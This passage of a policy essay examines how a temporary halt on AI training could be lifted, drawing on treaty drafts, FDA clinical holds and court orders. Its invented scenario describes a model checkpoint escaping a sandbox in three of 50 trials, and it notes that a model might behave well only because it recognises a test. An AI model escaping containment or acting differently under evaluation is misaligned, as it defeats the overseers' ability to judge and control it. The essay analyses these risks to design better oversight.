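Going ahead at once is worth 8, so it is the better choice when u exceeds about 30 per cent. Supporters of temporary halts therefore have their own reason to want a reliable way of ending them. The cases in the table are not a random sample, so they can't be used to find a realistic value for u.

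This result changes if the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, because going ahead is then worth −4 and even a permanent halt is better, at −2. If the chance is 10 per cent but the loss is 1,000, following the review is worth −5.8, which is also worse than a permanent halt. With a loss that large, the review is worth using only if it wrongly clears fewer than about 14 per cent of dangerous runs. People who think a run could end in human extinction would assume a far larger loss, so they would want a nearly perfect review before letting the run resume.

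In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when regulators know little about an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A temporary halt does roughly that. He also favours special precautions against catastrophe, partly because people fail to appreciate how large the expected loss can be. But he warns that both action and inaction can cause irreversible harm. A start-up that closes during a halt is unlikely to reopen, and a medical discovery delayed by years can't help patients who died in the meantime.

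The OECD says investment is irreversible when the equipment has only one use, as with some fishing boats. AI processors can do other work, so investment in them is easier to reverse.

### Lifting conditions for a worldwide halt

Some campaigners want a worldwide halt that ends only when superintelligence would be safe. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

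The statement does not name anyone to certify either condition. Governments could appoint an international scientific panel, as they did for climate change, but they would have to agree on its members. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that want to build superintelligence. Including them would add expertise to the panel but also give interested parties a say in whether the ban continued.

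A survey would be simpler, but officials would still have to decide how much agreement counts as consensus. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A standard requiring nine in ten researchers to put that chance below 1 per cent would not have been met, because at most 62 per cent of those respondents could have put it that low.

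It is also unclear what evidence would change their minds. Biologists reached a consensus on recombinant DNA by doing the experiments under containment. Under a ban on superintelligence, researchers could still study weaker systems, and the institute wants AI tools to remain available. But many supporters of a ban believe the hardest safety problems will appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, experiments on weaker systems might never produce the consensus the statement requires.

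Public support is easier to measure than scientific consensus but harder to define. In a poll quoted in a comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64 per cent of people did not want superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Governments could repeat such polls or hold referendums, but they would then have to decide what to do if one country's public approved and another's did not. Since most people in this poll wanted proof of safety first, the public might give its support once scientists agreed. The statement's backers could fairly reply that a two-line appeal is meant to win support, and that the details belong in a treaty.

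The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is lower than what some companies had already used by 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

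They expect the halt to last potentially for decades, and suggest that leaders might lift it when:

- researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend);
- experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

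Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each addition would make the ban harder to lift, and people may never agree on how to solve some of these problems.

The draft's articles on revision and duration contain none of these conditions. The agreement has no expiry date. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could amend it only by consensus, so either government could keep the ban in place after the other had decided it was unnecessary. A conference would review the agreement every three years but would not have to decide anything about the ban.

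Smaller corrections would be quicker. A technical body would test models that countries had declared and could change the computing limits, subject to the council's veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the head of this body could make emergency changes that stand for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

A country that thought the ban was a mistake could not easily leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later worked on superintelligence, other countries could still impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, attack it. The draft is much more specific about when such attacks must stop. The attacking state would have to publish its conditions for ending the operation and stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous activity had ceased.

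Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of weakening the agreement as an advantage, because it protects the ban from short-term pressure. They could also argue that a council with the power to amend the treaty already provides a way to end the ban. This position makes sense if the alternative is a substantial risk of extinction, since a permanent halt is the better choice under the earlier calculation when the loss is very large and the review is imperfect. But the same rules would keep the ban in place even if the risk turned out to be small. The draft could reduce that problem by requiring a scientific panel to report, before each three-year conference, which conditions remained unmet and what evidence would meet them. Either power could still refuse to lift the ban, but it would have to explain why.

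### Deadlines in drug trials and courts

Most halts on training would be national and much shorter, and American law already has procedures for stopping dangerous work at short notice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place a clinical hold on a drug trial, which delays its start or suspends it once under way. Under FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency can impose a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, so it can act before a drug has hurt anyone. Holds are routine, and FDA's drug centre recorded 380 in the 2022 fiscal year, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*.

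Unless patients are in immediate danger, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold. It can impose a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every problem cited, the agency has 30 days to reply, a deadline Congress wrote into law (FDA, 1998).

These deadlines do not guarantee a short hold, because the company can spend months preparing its answer and the 30 days begin only once that answer is complete. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) examined 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. Holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and holds over manufacturing took a median of 108. CGTLive (2024) reported an average of 6.2 months for holds on cell and gene therapies.

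The toxicity holds reduced the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15 per cent, while the median loss for large companies was zero. A halt on AI training would probably also hurt smaller developers more, because large developers have other products to sell.

FDA's system has two weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. First, a trial cannot resume until the agency gives permission, so a late answer prolongs the hold. The 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research continued past its deadline for the same reason. Second, the division directors who impose holds also decide whether to lift them, according to FDA's internal manual *MAPP 6030.1* (2018). A company can ask the agency to reconsider through its ombudsman and dispute procedure, but that review is still internal.

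The agency can also lift part of a hold. In July 2014 it stopped a trial of TKM-Ebola, an experimental drug for Ebola, after healthy volunteers showed signs of an immune reaction. A month later, during the West African epidemic, it eased the restrictions enough that infected patients could potentially receive the drug. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* praises this flexibility for avoiding an all-or-nothing choice. The drug was no safer in August, but people with Ebola faced much greater danger without treatment than healthy volunteers did.

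In one set of Chinese drug trials, long suspensions rarely ended in a restart. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* reports that 26 of 294 suspended trials had resumed, including only three of the 147 that had stopped for more than a year. Many had stopped because the drug did not work or for lack of money, so these figures do not measure how often regulators were wrong. They do suggest that a project cannot be counted on to remain intact through a year-long suspension.

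Courts act faster, through temporary restraining orders that preserve a situation until a judge can hear both sides. Rule 65 of the federal court rules (reproduced in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026) lets a judge issue one without notifying the other side only if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could respond. The order must state its reasons and expires within 14 days, although the judge can extend it for another period of the same length if there is good cause. The other side can ask the judge to cancel it on two days' notice. The judge must cancel it if the party that obtained it does not pursue its case at the next hearing.

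Anyone who obtains such an order must normally deposit money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. A similar exemption for AI halts would leave developers to pay for the government's mistakes and would do nothing to discourage unnecessary orders. Full compensation, however, might make officials too reluctant to act when the possible loss was many times the cost of a halt. A compromise would be to compensate developers only if officials missed a deadline or withheld evidence.

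### One halt order from day 0 to day 180

An AI law could combine the courts' short time limits with the FDA's duty to answer the developer. Suppose that, after 60 days, the government stops the 100-day training run from the earlier example, which costs $4.8 million a day. In this invented case, independent testers have found that the latest checkpoint escaped from a sandbox in three of 50 trials. An intelligence agency also suspects that an employee is passing files to a foreign government.

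| Day | What the law requires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A written order with reasons | The run stops, and the developer uses its processors for other work |
| 3 | A judge's approval, or the order ends | The judge approves the halt until day 14 |
| 14 | A full hearing | The judge continues the halt but allows safety tests |
| 45 | A report from independent testers | They trace the escapes to faulty training tasks |
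| 60 | No deadline, since the developer chooses when to respond | The developer removes the tasks and proposes to restart from an older checkpoint |
| 90 | A written answer from the agency | Training can resume in ten-day stages, with tests after each |
| 163 | Results of the final tests | The finished model passes |
| 180 | Expiry of the order and publication of an inquiry | The order ends |

The order on day 0 names one run, describes the three escapes and explains what would end the halt. Written reasons give the developer a specific claim to answer, which Anthropic did not have in June. But officials who write their reasons within hours may identify the wrong danger and later feel bound to defend their mistake. The law should let them change the reasons if they return to the judge with new evidence.

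On day 3, the judge has to decide quickly about a technology that few judges understand, and will probably defer to the government. The first approval may then make a weak order look stronger than it is, so it lasts only until day 14, the same limit as for a restraining order. By then, a technical adviser who works for neither side can examine the test results.

The suspicion about the employee is secret because revealing it could expose the government's source. British courts handle such evidence through closed material procedures, which let the government use it in a civil case without showing it to the other side. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that special advocates are meant to reduce the resulting unfairness. These are lawyers with security clearance who challenge the evidence on behalf of the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they normally cannot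 discuss the case with that party.

In the imagined hearing, an advocate shows that the suspicion comes from a single unreliable source. The judge gives the suspicion little weight but continues the halt because of the escapes. A judge who had heard only from the government might also have relied on the suspicion.

Britain's experience also shows how badly this can work. The Society of Conservative Lawyers points out that people can lose a case without knowing why. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that in April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, refused new appointments because of defects in the system. They complained that the government gave them too little support. The UK Government maintains that the procedure properly balances open justice against national security.

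For an AI case, the law could require a summary that lets the developer respond to the main allegation. It could also give each advocate a security-cleared engineer who can spot technical errors. If a summary would reveal the source, the judge could refuse to rely on that evidence unless the government disclosed more.

Testing continues throughout the halt, in a sealed facility, because otherwise nobody would learn whether the order was justified. But testing could cause the harm the order is meant to prevent, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Testers can reduce this danger by attacking their own sandbox before they load the model, as OpenAI did during its September pause. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Testers cannot fully rule this out, so passing the tests does not lead to unrestricted training.

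On day 60, the developer submits a safety case for restarting from a checkpoint saved eight days before the halt, when the model had not yet learned to escape. The developer reports no escapes in 600 trials of that version, so by the 3/n rule the true rate is probably below 0.5 per cent. That is much lower than three in 50, but a rate somewhat below 0.5 per cent could still mean many escapes over a full training run. The agency therefore allows ten days of training at a time and tests the model before each further stage.

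The government's burden of proof grows as the case proceeds. At first, it needs only credible evidence of a serious danger. From day 14, it must also show that it is investigating. Once the developer has answered every stated concern, the agency has to identify a specific danger that remains and a way to test for it.

The rule should shift the duty to produce evidence but leave the acceptable level of risk unchanged. If it also required proof that disaster is more likely than not, a court would have to allow a training run with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, even though the earlier calculation favours a halt above about 17 per cent. The most serious danger may still be one that nobody can yet describe, and training in stages gives testers some chance of noticing it.

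If the agency failed to answer by day 90, the case would go to the judge within a week. This avoids FDA's rule, under which the agency's delay prolongs the hold, but it doesn't let a dangerous run resume just because the agency was short of staff.

The order expires on day 180, whatever stage the case has reached. Congress could extend it, perhaps with a larger majority required for each extension, as Ackerman proposed. A fixed date could end the halt while the danger remains, and a developer might delay its answers until then. The law could pause the 180-day count while a developer withheld records. Officials could also seek a new order if the staged tests exposed a new danger, but not on the original evidence alone, because that would let them renew the halt indefinitely.

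In this example, training finishes on day 158 instead of day 40. If the processors had stood idle whenever training stopped, the stoppages and the eight repeated days would have cost about $566 million. The developer avoids much of that cost because the order lets it use the processors for other work. But no later ruling can restore the nearly four months the developer loses to its rivals.

A public inquiry reports on day 180. It can judge whether officials had good grounds for the order, met their deadlines and changed their view when the evidence changed, but it can't establish whether the original run would have caused harm. It should publish the probabilities that officials and testers gave at each stage, so that others can check them against the results of many orders. However, officials who expect public criticism may become too cautious, and a detailed report could help attackers.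 The inquiry could criticise decisions only in light of what officials knew at the time, and keep technical weaknesses in a secret annex.

A duty to hold an inquiry achieves little if the government can postpone the inquiry. British law required a review of the first five years of closed material procedures, a period that ended in June 2018. The reviewer, a retired judge, began work in February 2021 and finished that December (UK Government, *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*). The government published his report in November 2022 and took another year and a half to respond. In *Washed-up*, a special advocate's reply to that response, McCullough (2024) complains that the government rejected some of the important recommendations. An AI law should therefore appoint the inquiry on day 0, set its publication date and let it publish without the government's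 permission.
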